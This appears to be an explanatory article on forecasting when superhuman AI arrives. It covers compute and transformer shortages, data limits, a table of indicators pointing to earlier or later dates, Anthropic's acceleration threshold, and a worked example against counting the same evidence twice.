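Laboratories can work around more shortages when they have more time. For example, they can rent turbines within months and get extra electrical transformers within years. A shortage that limits a laboratory's work this month may therefore have little effect on a forecast for 2035.

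Nobody knows which row describes AI research, because there is little evidence on whether careful thought can replace large experiments. It is also unclear how much data limits will slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite work suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, a shortage of text would matter less. Lifland, however, expects that including data limits in his team's model would make its forecast dates slightly later.

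### What should change the estimate

Several measurements could help settle these disagreements. In the table, "earlier" and "later" refer to the date of superhuman AI.

| Measurement | Points to an earlier date | Points to a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress at each laboratory, including unreleased models | Several generations in a row each improve faster than the last | The speed-up of 2026 proves to be a single jump |
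| Research productivity added by each ECI point | It rises from about 9% past the 15% threshold | It levels off or falls |
| Share of a laboratory's technical advances that AI produces | It rises while people need to correct less of the work | It stalls, or checking takes up the time saved |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | It stays above threefold even when chips are scarce | It slows along with chips |
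| Yearly growth in chips used | It stays near 4.5-fold | It falls to 2.5-fold or below |
| Leading company's revenue compared with ability | It keeps rising tenfold for every 15 ECI points | Use grows but revenue doesn't |
| Work that a computer can't mark | METR's staff start to find AI-designed evaluations useful | The gap between checkable and other work widens |
| Waits for transformers and grid connections | They shorten, or companies find ways around them | They lengthen while finished chips sit unplugged |
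| Deliberate pauses | They end within weeks | They last many months and bind every rival |

Laboratories could publish much of this. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI, and how much AI contributes to technical advances. Companies could disclose all three without revealing their methods. OpenAI has begun to publish how the perplexity of its models has improved during the initial training on text, which would show whether progress in that stage of training is slowing.

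The revenue figure comes from the AI Futures Project. By the earlier calculation, tenfold revenue growth for every 15 points gives the training-compute route a strength of about one at the leading company. That is enough to keep progress accelerating if better models caused all of the growth. The project expects the company's revenue growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year, which would lower the strength to 0.7 to 0.8 at 15 points a year.

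Anthropic may already have met its own definition of "dramatic acceleration." Its safety policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. The company told investors that it might be about to meet this definition, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A pace that doubles and then holds steady would also meet the definition without implying superintelligence that soon, so the next few measurements of the pace matter more than whether it has already doubled.

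A reader should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose someone starts with a 30% chance that AI research is speeding itself up, then learns something twice as likely to appear if it is than if it isn't. The odds rise from 3:7 to 6:7, and the chance becomes 46%. Three independent findings of this kind would raise the chance from 30% to 77%. But Lifland's new dates, Cotra's essay and much of the other discussion in November all drew on METR's study of one company. Someone who has already taken that study into account should change their estimate much less on hearing that the forecasters have changed theirs.
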